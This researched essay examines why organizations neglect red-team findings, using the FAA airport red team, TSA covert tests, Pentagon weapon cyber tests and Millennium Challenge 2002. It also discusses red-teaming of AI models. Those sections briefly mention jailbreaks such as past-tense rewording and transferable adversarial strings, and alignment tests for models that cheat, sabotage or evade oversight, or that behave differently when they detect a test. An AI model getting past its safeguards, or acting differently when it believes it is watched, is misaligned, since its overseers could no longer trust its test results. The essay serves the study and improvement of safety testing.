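# Why Organizations Discount Adversarial Test Results

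## From a test finding to a repair

An adversarial test is a test in which people or programs try to make a system fail as a real opponent would. The group that runs it, called a red team, may come from inside or outside the organization. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team testing airport security before September 2001, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now run similar tests on new models before release. A finding is a specific weakness shown by the test and reported to the organization. The organization still has to act on it, and in some well-documented cases nobody did until after a disaster. Explanations include unclear responsibility, the cost of the repair, and the treatment of the person who reported the finding.

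In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. Defenders are still called the blue team. American analysts kept red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term "red team" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

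### How an adversarial test differs from an inspection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the country's official glossary of security terms. It defines a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate a possible adversary's attack in order to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Its definition of a *red team exercise* requires the exercise to reflect real-world conditions.

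An inspector checks whether the safeguards required by a standard are in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organization or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. A red team starts from an opponent's goal, such as stealing a file or getting a weapon past a checkpoint, and looks for any way to achieve it, including ways that no standard mentions.

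A checklist and an adversarial test can produce opposite results for the same system. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a Pentagon weapon system that had the access controls a checklist would require. But its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

The label "red teaming" is a poor guide to which method is in use. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. One interviewee's test of a government chatbot was closer to an inspection. The interviewee took an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

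Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which a fixed set of test questions cannot do. But Bengio and colleagues note that the outcome then depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the system can use. Another team might find something else, or nothing. A successful attack proves that the attack works under the conditions of the test, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

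### The kinds of AI test

A system card is a document that describes a model and the tests its developer ran on it. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) lists tests of the model's safeguards, an assessment of its alignment and evaluations of its dangerous capabilities. A finding means something different in each of these categories.

Red-teaming of safeguards is the closest to ordinary security work. Testers try to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse, often by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around the restrictions. Each finding is an attack that works, and there can be a great many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Repairing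 that many weaknesses one at a time is impractical, so the developer has to look for the patterns behind them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. Testers sometimes use a version of the model without its trained refusals, because refusals can hide an ability. A worrying result means the model has performed well, so the repair is to put safeguards around the ability or hold the model back, rather than to fix a defect in the usual sense. Many developers publish a safety framework that says in advance which they will do once measured ability reaches a given level, called a capability threshold. Test results are often less definite than a working attack. According to Casper and colleagues, several developers have reported only that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical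 or cyber capabilities, which leaves managers more room for interpretation.

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intended. A model may be able to deceive its users but never do so, so the tester typically builds a situation in which the model could cheat, sabotage a task or evade oversight, and watches what it does. The finding is a tendency, which may appear in only a small share of runs. These results are harder to interpret because some models can detect that they are in a test and may behave differently because of it.

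Of the three tests, only the safeguard test always imitates an outside opponent. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that people in AI use "adversarial" both for malicious attacks and for any test under extreme conditions. The broader meaning works well enough here, because all three tests end with someone reporting an unwelcome result to someone else.

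### Who receives the results

The people responsible for a system usually repair the problems that testers find. One tester told Ren and colleagues that the routine is to plan the attack, run it, analyse the results, write a report, and share the problems and suggested improvements with the relevant departments.

AI developers also send the results to whoever decides on release, which at some companies is an internal panel. The results can change the company's stated view of a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card that raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. System cards give the public a condensed version of the results. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers to share certain information about risks.

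Outside evaluators do part of the testing, on terms that the developer largely sets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues could identify no established mechanism for checking that judgment before the model is released. So the organization that receives a finding is normally also the one that would pay for the repair, and in AI there is often nobody above it to ask what it did about the finding.

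### Five steps

A finding has to get through five steps before anyone can say with confidence that the weakness is gone.

1. The testers report it intact, so that the people who can decide learn what the attack was and what it achieved.
2. Those people believe it, meaning they accept both that the weakness exists and that it matters.
3. They assign it to a particular person or office with the authority and money to act.
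4. That person or office repairs the weakness.
5. Testers carry out a retest: they repeat the original attack after the repair to see whether it still works.

Majumdar and colleagues list similar steps for AI: track the problem, rank it by risk, mitigate it, and verify the fix. They call red-teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

Each step can go wrong. A report loses detail as people summarize it for the level above, and a reader who doesn't know which version of the system the testers attacked, or what counted as success, has little basis for judging the result. Assignment matters enough that many industries keep a risk register, a list that gives every known risk an owner and a plan. Repair depends heavily on timing. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed placed red-teaming after the software was built, and four placed it just before public release.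 By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design means redoing finished work.

Retesting is easy to skip because the repair already feels like the end of the job. It is also harder for AI models than for most software. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester who replays only the original wording could pass a model that is still vulnerable to nearly the same attack. A good retest also tries close variants and checks that the repair has not broken something else.

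Five steps lose more findings than one might expect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time and that the steps are independent. Of 100 findings, 80 arrive intact, 64 of those win belief, about 51 get an owner, 41 get a repair and 33 pass a retest:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If an organization completes each of the five steps correctly 80% of the time, about a third of findings end in a confirmed repair. If it counted repairs without retesting them, it would report 41%. Perfecting a single step would also raise the confirmed rate only to 41%, while raising all five steps to 95% would raise it to 77%.

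This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the same fifth of findings failed at every step, 80% would get through, whereas none would if each step lost a different fifth. Real organizations are probably somewhere in between. Some clustering is likely, since people would rather not believe or own a finding that is expensive to fix. In that case more than 33% of findings get through, but the ones that drop out are disproportionately the difficult ones.

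### Discounting, and what is not discounting

Discounting a finding means giving it less weight in a decision than the evidence supports. Leaving a weakness unrepaired doesn't necessarily mean that the finding was discounted. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that an attacker will use a weakness this year, at a cost of $50 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. A manager who rejects a $1 million repair because the attack "feels like" a 1% chance is discounting the finding. But a manager who accepts the 10% estimate could reject an $8 million repair that protects the system for only that year without discounting the finding, because the repair costs more than the expected loss.

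The second manager's decision is a justified rejection. Majumdar and colleagues say that organizations need not address every risk a red team identifies. Two good reasons not to make a repair are its cost and the danger it could create. A faulty software patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in a missile. Testing a patch for a complex weapon can take months, and GAO accepted this as a valid reason for delay.

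A finding may also show less than it seems to. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports on AI rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. If a model's dangerous-looking answer adds nothing to what a search would find, the finding deserves less weight. But someone has to make that comparison, because assuming its result is another way of discounting the finding without evidence. In practice, the best sign that a rejection is justified is a written reason, from a named person, that someone with no stake in the project could check.

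Deliberate suppression is different because the people responsible may take the finding very seriously. One tester told Ren and colleagues about breaking into the back end of an AI weather-forecasting product through a flaw that the defenders could not fix. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, so they do not seem to have underrated the finding. On the fifth day of another test, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

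An organization may also be unaware of a weakness because no test took place or the testers missed it. Testers are more likely to miss a weakness when tests are short or access is restricted. If an organization restricts its testers to avoid finding out, its ignorance is close to suppression, and outsiders can seldom tell the two apart.

Sorting a real case into one of these categories requires a record of who knew what, and when. Hindsight is a serious problem because, after a disaster, the ignored warning looks decisive and we easily forget that the same people had received other warnings that came to nothing.

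The main explanations for discounting and inaction apply to different steps:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the finding | Everyone who has a copy can treat it as someone else's job | Assignment |
| The realism objection | Officials argue that the finding does not count because the test differed from real conditions | Belief |
| Normalization of deviance (the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term) | A group comes to treat a known departure from its own standards as acceptable | Belief that the weakness matters |
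| Cost | The repair costs more than it visibly earns for whoever must pay | Repair |
| Discrediting the reporter | Colleagues judge the person instead of the evidence, and others learn to keep quiet | Reporting and belief |
| Adaptation failure (the political scientist Amy Zegart's term) | An agency does not change enough to keep pace with a changed threat | Assignment and repair |

None of these obstacles is specific to retesting, but most of them can prevent a retest. A retest needs an owner and a budget, and it may produce a second unwelcome finding after managers have told their superiors that the weakness is fixed.

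## Findings that nobody is responsible for fixing

A weakness can stay open even when testers report it in full and the people who receive the report believe it, because fixing it is nobody's job. Much of the airport red team's work at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended this way. The case is unusually well documented because a team member, Bogdan Dzakovic, took it to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated, and the Office of Special Counsel (2003) reported the results to the president in a long letter.

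### The FAA red team

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the head of the FAA promised Congress and a presidential commission that airline security would improve. The FAA set up the red team in 1990 to help keep that promise. The team, which had four to eight members at a time, travelled to major airports in the United States and abroad and tried to sneak simulated bombs and other threats past security.

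The FAA's field offices already oversaw day-to-day airport security and ran their own tests as part of law enforcement. Airlines hired the screeners and could face a penalty if the screeners failed, so the FAA designed the field tests to be fair to the industry. An inspector would put a simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it, whereas the red team hid its bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist might.

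An easy test is a reasonable basis for a fine, since a screener who misses an obvious bomb has failed. But a high score on it is weak evidence that the screener would stop someone who is trying to hide the bomb. Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003) that the field offices' tests and the red team's tests gave nearly opposite results in 1998. Where a field office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team would report about 10%, and at one airport about 3%. These are one participant's round figures, but the inspector general also found that the team reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA headquarters had asked for the 1998 tests to check whether the field offices' results were valid.

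The team's starkest result came from Frankfurt in 1996, where it tested the X-ray screening of checked baggage for US airlines. Screeners missed the simulated bomb in all of the first 13 of 60 planned tests, and the FAA suspended testing to give the airlines a chance to improve. When the team resumed a few months later, screeners missed the bomb in all 18 further tests, and Admiral Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security, ended the project. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because even screeners who could catch one such bag in ten would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all 31, assuming the tests were independent (0.9³¹ ≈ 0.04).

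### What happened to a finding inside the FAA

The red team sent its written reports to the security division at FAA headquarters. Headquarters then sent letters of correction to airlines, and the FAA sometimes imposed fines. Follow-up usually stopped there. Headquarters considered the field offices responsible for following up but did not routinely send them the correction letters, so a field office could be unaware that headquarters had asked for a fix. Headquarters also did not track whether anyone had solved the problem at the airport.

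The red team could not do follow-up testing itself, because headquarters did not consider it part of the team's mission. The team sometimes went back to an airport, but Dzakovic said those visits were for different tests. The inspector general found evidence of only one return trip scheduled for follow-up, in a handwritten note in a mission folder. The field offices' standard tests were no substitute for a retest, because a screener who had learned to spot a bomb in a half-empty suitcase could pass one and still miss the bag the red team had used.

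Few of these arrangements were in writing. The inspector general found only one document describing the team's work, a "Concept of Operations" that its manager, Leo Boivin, wrote in 1994. It did not specify the types of test, how to choose airports or what a report should contain. The team also had no procedure for using its reports to improve security.

A finding could lead to action when someone told the field office about it. In April 1998 the team was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, testing whether an airline would notice that a passenger had checked a bag and not boarded. A power cut had taken down the airline's automated system. Headquarters staff told the local field unit, which investigated and found that the tester's bag had never left Miami. The FAA still sent the airline a letter of correction for not following the manual procedure properly.

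Over the team's eleven years, its reports generally did not lead the screening companies to improve in lasting ways. When the inspector general's staff ran their own undercover tests after September 2001, they too found "an alarmingly high incidence of testing failures".

Disbelief does not explain this very well, because senior officials seem to have accepted the Frankfurt results and even used them. According to the inspector general, headquarters had expected poor results because the X-ray machines of the time produced murky black-and-white images. It had ordered the tests to get numbers that would persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detectors. But nobody was responsible for the routine work of getting a weakness repaired and retested at a particular airport.

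### Mismanagement or cover-up

Dzakovic himself alleged that FAA managers deliberately suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. He said they forbade return visits to the worst airports, warned field offices of tests in advance and told testers to leave things out of reports. According to the Office of Special Counsel's summary, the inspector general's investigation substantiated gross mismanagement of the red team that created "a substantial and specific danger to public safety". The investigation did not find a deliberate cover-up.

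A binder of the team's statistics is the best evidence against a cover-up. Dzakovic had said it would show that managers abandoned each kind of test once failure rates got too high, but the inspector general's staff went through it and found that the team had kept running all its main types of test despite the failures.

The dispute over advance warning is harder to settle. In August 1999 Boivin told the team to contact airport security managers before testing a type of explosives detector because, he said, testers kept finding the machines broken or without a trained operator. Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that his first two trips under the new rule produced perfect scores, and that the scores fell again when he stopped giving notice. The inspector general compared all the trips and found a slightly higher failure rate after the rule. But several testers were ignoring the rule, and Dzakovic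 said the team had also moved to objects that were harder to recognize, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of warnings. The two perfect scores are weak evidence too, especially since Dzakovic had taken part in missions with perfect scores before the rule existed.

The investigation also had gaps. Its conclusion that retesting was not the red team's job rested on the document Boivin had written and on testimony from Boivin and Flynn, the two managers Dzakovic accused of forbidding retests. After reaching that conclusion, the inspector general did not examine what the team did on most of its return trips. One witness who might have supported Dzakovic on advance warnings declined to be interviewed, citing fear of retaliation. Dzakovic called the investigation superficial and told the commission that it had left out his documents and many of his witnesses. The inspector general's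 staff interviewed him again in March 2003 and did not change their findings.

According to the inspector general, after the 31 misses in Frankfurt, the FAA's regional manager for Europe and his inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed. The manager also met a senior German transport official, and Germany agreed to add further layers of security. Nobody told the red team, and Dzakovic testified, wrongly, that the FAA had taken no action. To the team's members, a finding that led to action looked the same as one that headquarters had discarded, and some of Dzakovic's certainty about a cover-up may have come from that silence. He also says the team never went back to repeat the attack, so the FAA didn't test whether the screeners could find the bombs after their training.

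This evidence clearly establishes neglect but neither proves nor disproves a cover-up. The Office of Special Counsel considered the difference secondary because security suffered either way. But the difference matters for the remedy, because a tracking system can rescue findings that get lost between offices but will do little if the managers who run it would rather not know. The Office of Special Counsel was also dissatisfied that nobody had identified the managers responsible. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had instead barred former red team members, whom the inspector general had not accused of anything, from its own covert testing.

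### Whether the TSA did better

Congress created the TSA after the September 11 attacks and put government employees in charge of airport screening. The same agency now ran both the checkpoints and the covert tests, so findings no longer had to pass from a regulator to an airline. Its head, Admiral James Loy, promised that the TSA would track recommendations from covert tests, follow up with officials who did not respond in time, and compare each airport's results over the years. Dzakovic conceded that the TSA was distributing test results well, but doubted that it had the means to make sure anyone fixed the problems.

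In 2008 GAO urged the TSA to record the causes of test failures and to develop a systematic way of evaluating recommendations from covert tests. In 2015 the TSA reviewed its own procedures and concluded that they did not provide enough accountability to get vulnerabilities closed. Its testers said they had no authority to make other offices help. The TSA responded by creating a central process in which a senior committee or a cross-agency team would find an owner for each vulnerability and follow it until it was closed.

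GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) followed nine vulnerabilities that the TSA's testers had submitted to this process. By September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had closed one, two years after the testers submitted it, because the office concerned had changed its policy. The other eight looked like this:

| Status in GAO's review | Number | Time in the process |
|---|---|---|
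| Owner assigned, repair work in progress or not yet begun | 5 | 9 to 30 months |
| No owner assigned | 3 | 4, 5 and 7 months |

The last three vulnerabilities got owners in September 2018, during GAO's audit. Even among the five vulnerabilities with owners, only three were being repaired. In one case, the TSA blamed a delay of more than two years on staff changes in the office that owned the problem. The TSA had also made one office responsible for enforcing deadlines, but that office had not set any.

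TSA officials had a partial defence, because some repairs needed new technology and work from several offices. The testers also helped put temporary measures in place. For example, airports received interim guidance when explosives specialists were using equipment incorrectly to clear passengers. Six of the nine vulnerabilities did not directly concern checkpoint or baggage screening, so the nine are also a poor measure of how safe the checkpoints were. GAO accepted that complex repairs take time, but pointed out that managers could set longer deadlines for them.

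The old contrast between easy and hard tests also persisted. Airport staff ran some of the TSA's covert tests, and a team from headquarters ran others. Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO watched; the number of failures in the headquarters tests is classified. In later testimony, GAO suggested that local results might be unreliable, partly because the test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint, where screeners could see that a test was in progress.

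In June 2019, repairs had still not closed any of the nine vulnerabilities. That month the TSA revised its rules to require an owner for every vulnerability within 60 days. In September it added a senior sponsor for each one and a quarterly review, with missed deadlines reported to a group that includes the head of the agency. By 2020 GAO had closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented because the TSA had changed its procedures. Those changes improved how findings get assigned, but they are not evidence that anyone repaired the original vulnerabilities. Even the TSA's process treated retesting after closure as optional.

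The homeland security inspector general's office told Congress in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that the TSA had agreed to all eight recommendations from an earlier round of the office's covert tests and had so far completed one. The office's later tests of checked baggage screening, reported in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), found further weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment. We should be careful with the 2022 result, because a good red team will nearly always find something, and without the classified details outsiders can't tell whether these weaknesses were old or new.

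### A finding the TSA was not allowed to see

In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints, saying that better technology and several layers of security made this safe. The department's inspector general then ran covert tests and found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. He warned the secretary, Kristi Noem, in an urgent letter that August.

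CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports, based on the inspector general's correspondence, that the department then classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people: seven of its own employees, two in the inspector general's office, three members of Congress and one White House official. None of them was in the TSA's leadership. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. The inspector general asked the department to lift the restriction so that his staff could discuss the finding with the agency that would have to fix it, but got no answer.

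The final report came out on November 1, 2025. The department missed the 90-day deadline to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. The department disputes his account, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded an end to the shoes-on policy (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, still defended the policy in November 2026, telling a House hearing that it had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

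Such a finding should be kept from the public because it could show an attacker what to do, but not from the people who run the checkpoints. At the FAA, findings got lost because nobody had built a system to send them to the right people. Here a system existed, with a legal deadline, but the department's leaders cut the responsible agency out of it. The 60-day rule of 2019 doesn't help if the officials who are supposed to name an owner for a finding cannot read it.

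The same department can follow up well in other settings. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) put the department's rate of implementing recommendations from five years earlier at 86%, compared with 77% for the government as a whole. This isn't a repair rate for test findings, because the recommendations come from auditors and many are easier to carry out than a repair to a screening system. But GAO addresses each recommendation to a named agency and publishes its status until it closes, and the red team's findings lacked roughly that kind of assignment and tracking.

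### AI flaws reported by outsiders

FAA testers knew which office should receive their reports, but someone outside an AI company who discovers a dangerous flaw in its model may not know where to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting practices for general-purpose AI are far behind those for ordinary software. Software companies commonly publish an address for security reports, and many pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for valid ones. If a flaw affects several companies, an independent body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all of them.

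AI flaws often fall outside bug bounty programs. OpenAI's program, launched in 2023, covered conventional security bugs but excluded problems with what the model wrote, including jailbreaks, which went to a separate feedback form. In 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for some jailbreaks, though at first only to invited testers and only for attacks that worked across many dangerous topics. A flaw such as persistent bias or a leak of personal data from the training set might fit neither kind of program. Outside testers also take a legal risk, because the tests they need to run can violate a company's terms of use, and they can lose their accounts.

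Even a well-run reporting desk may belong to a company that isn't the right one to fix the flaw. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it for medical use and a third builds it into an app for patients. A tester who gets dangerous advice from the app could reasonably report it to any of the three. The app maker can filter the answer but can't retrain the model, and the original developer may never have seen the medical version. Each company can treat the flaw as another's responsibility, much as FAA headquarters and its field offices did.

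Competitors' models can also share flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that defeat safety training, and showed that the same strings could work on commercial chatbots from different companies. Reporting the flaw to only one of those companies would have left the others exposed.

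Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form that would help a company reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. They want developers to accept reports on a much wider range of flaws and to promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith. They also recommend shared infrastructure that would send each report to everyone it affects. These measures would help with reporting flaws and, to some extent, with assigning responsibility for fixing them.

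An obvious objection is that if one competition can turn up tens of thousands of exploits, a company that invited reports on every kind of flaw could receive far more than its staff could read. A standard form makes sorting reports easier, but somebody still has to decide which ones engineers should work on. A shared clearing house could even make companies less likely to take responsibility for a fix, if ten of them received the same report and each assumed another would work out the repair.

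The proposals also leave the last two steps, repair and retest, mostly to the developer. An outsider can replay the original attack on the public version of a model, but if the attack no longer works, they often can't tell whether the company repaired the weakness, blocked that exact wording or replaced the model for unrelated reasons. Unless the company explains what it changed, the person who found the flaw is in much the same position as the red team after Frankfurt.

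## Calling the test unrealistic

An office can be responsible for acting on a finding and still do nothing because its staff don't accept the result. They may object that the test was unrealistic. Every test differs from real conditions in some way, so staff can always make this objection, and sometimes they are right. Pentagon officials made it about cyberattack tests on new weapons, and US commanders made it about a war game in which they lost a fleet.

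### Cyberattack tests on new weapons

Between 2012 and 2017, military test teams attacked the computer systems of major weapons late in development. GAO reviewed a selection of their reports for its 2018 study and found that nearly all the major programs tested in those years had weaknesses that could let an enemy compromise the weapon's mission.

One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so the testers looked it up online. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another worked inside a system unnoticed for several weeks. A few systems did better. One of them kept out remote attackers, but not people with a login or physical access.

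A Pentagon test official told GAO that speed is a poor measure of security, because an enemy with months to work would not care whether a password took hours or days to break. That is fair, but the quick successes do show that the attacks needed little skill. The teams mostly used basic to moderate tools, and some of their software was free to download.

Some of the weaknesses were old. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the new team used the same weaknesses to take control. Officials there said they had a solution but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. They seem to have believed the finding but lost track of the repair, much as the FAA did.

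Disbelief was more evident when GAO interviewed officials from nine weapons programs. Many said their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Officials from one program objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for design details, and said a test was unrealistic if the program office had to point out the problem areas.

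The test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected this objection. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and outside circumstances limited one team to 41 hours on the system, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years. Giving testers a head start makes up for some of the missing time. The Pentagon's own description of an "advanced" threat includes attackers who build up detailed technical knowledge of their target.

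The tests also differed from real conditions in ways that protected the weapons. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on, and another could not enter through classified networks. The teams generally did not test industrial control systems. All the objections GAO recorded were about differences that had helped the testers.

The testers' reply is a strong defence of the method, but it doesn't settle every finding. A tester who is given a login has a big advantage over a remote attacker, and some attacks may have depended on it, though looking up a default password online did not. GAO chose the nine programs deliberately rather than at random and did not count how many officials objected, so we know that officials raised the objection but not how common it was. GAO evidently thought it mattered, because its presentation *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*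 (Chitikila, 2019) listed "discounting results" among the challenges the department had to overcome.

Cristina Chaplain, a director at GAO, suggested in The Intercept's *"An Entire Generation" of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* that officials trusted their own systems because the military overrated secrecy and isolation as protection. Several program officials had pointed out to GAO that their weapons had no direct internet connection, but attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers.

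### Later evidence on the weapons

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, one Army red team took part in more than 200 events in fiscal 2018 and achieved its aims in most of them, but needed more time in a growing number of cases. The extra time is a modest sign of better defences, unless the team was also choosing harder targets.

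In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that newer programs were doing or planning more cybersecurity tests during development. But three of the five programs whose contracts it examined had signed them without cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor only has to deliver what is in the contract. The Army issued guidance on this in 2022, and the Navy was still drafting its own in March 2024.

More recent reports are about whether the Pentagon can test well enough. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against newer threats, including cyberattack. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to look for cyber weaknesses early, when they are much cheaper to fix. But it had too little data that year to judge whether Cyber Command's warfighting architecture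 could withstand a cyberattack, and it repeated advice from the two previous years.

The office has also lost staff. GAO reported in June 2026 that cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more programs, often outside their fields. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO was warning of a risk and had not confirmed that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected problem. The Pentagon tests more weapons earlier than it did before 2018, but there is little public evidence that the weapons have become harder to break into.

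### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about realism came from a war game called Millennium Challenge. US Joint Forces Command spent two years and $250 million on it at the request of Congress. The game ran for three weeks in the summer of 2002 and combined computer simulation with live troops. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the aim was to assess a set of new war-fighting concepts called "rapid decisive operations". In the scenario, set in 2007, a blue team of 350 people played the US side. An opposing force of 90, led by retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile commander in the Persian Gulf.

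Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials. General William Kernan, the head of the command, had announced that the opposing force would have free play and could win. When the blue team issued an ultimatum that included surrender, Van Riper decided to strike first. His side fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives charged the fleet. The attack sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

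Live troops were waiting at bases across the country to practise a landing, and the command had only 36 hours to use them. Kernan had the controllers refloat the ships. Controllers then forbade the opposing force to shoot at the aircraft carrying blue's troops and told it to put its air defences in the open, where blue could destroy them. They also refused to let it use chemical weapons. Under one rule for the night shift, red forces "will not initiate combat but Blue may". When the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

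Van Riper set out his complaint that August in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper objected more to what followed the refloating than to the refloating itself. On 5 August, for example, blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, so the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. He concluded that the outcome had been fixed since at least 31 July and that nobody could use it to show that the concepts worked.

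Kernan answered Van Riper at a Pentagon briefing in September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Millennium Challenge was an experiment, but Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. The command wanted to see whether new headquarters arrangements and ways of sharing information worked, so it had to get through the whole program. A real commander who found chemical weapons at a landing site would wait or go elsewhere, but the experiment had the transport planes for only 36 hours. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, though he wished he had never used the words "free play".

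He also objected that the sinking of the fleet was unrealistic. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes, and the simulation had moved its own fleet to match them. That put the simulated ships just off the coast, when the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The controllers had also switched off part of the ships' simulated self-defence because it kept attacking commercial traffic. Either problem could have made Van Riper's attack much easier. One reporter asked whether the Navy didn't want to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters anyway. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, thought this was an unfair description of the test.

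Van Riper's report describes a partial check on the result. Staff had found a different flaw, which stopped blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage removed every hit by those missiles, judged the losses again, and found that blue would have lost one ship fewer. The controllers' official count was only four ships destroyed, a figure Van Riper says they worked out from what blue needed to carry on.

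This check is good evidence that the one flaw didn't decide the battle, but it didn't test the effect of the fleet's position or its missing defences. Someone could have rerun the battle in simulation with both corrected. Kernan told reporters that he preferred simulation for such work because it can be reset and repeated, but he did not mention a rerun of this battle. Blue fended off later attacks, but the rules changed so much that those fights are a poor substitute for a retest.

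The game was also unrealistic in blue's favour. Blue had an airborne laser that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned, by Van Riper's count.

Refloating the ships was reasonable, since otherwise thousands of troops would have missed their training. The scripting did more damage to the test. According to Zenko, the command admitted in its final report, which was not public for about ten years, that controllers had constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed blue's victory. Blue would have won whether or not its concepts worked, so its victory was no evidence for them.

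The command did pay some attention to the loss of the fleet. Cash told reporters that the controllers had seen the attack coming and watched blue's staff miss it, and he counted that as a failure of a new intelligence method they were testing. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which is hard to reconcile with Zenko's report that officials told the press every major concept had been validated. The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, called the defeat a disaster that taught everyone a great lesson. By his own estimate, he later set up at least 20 red teams.

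### How much an imperfect test should change a belief

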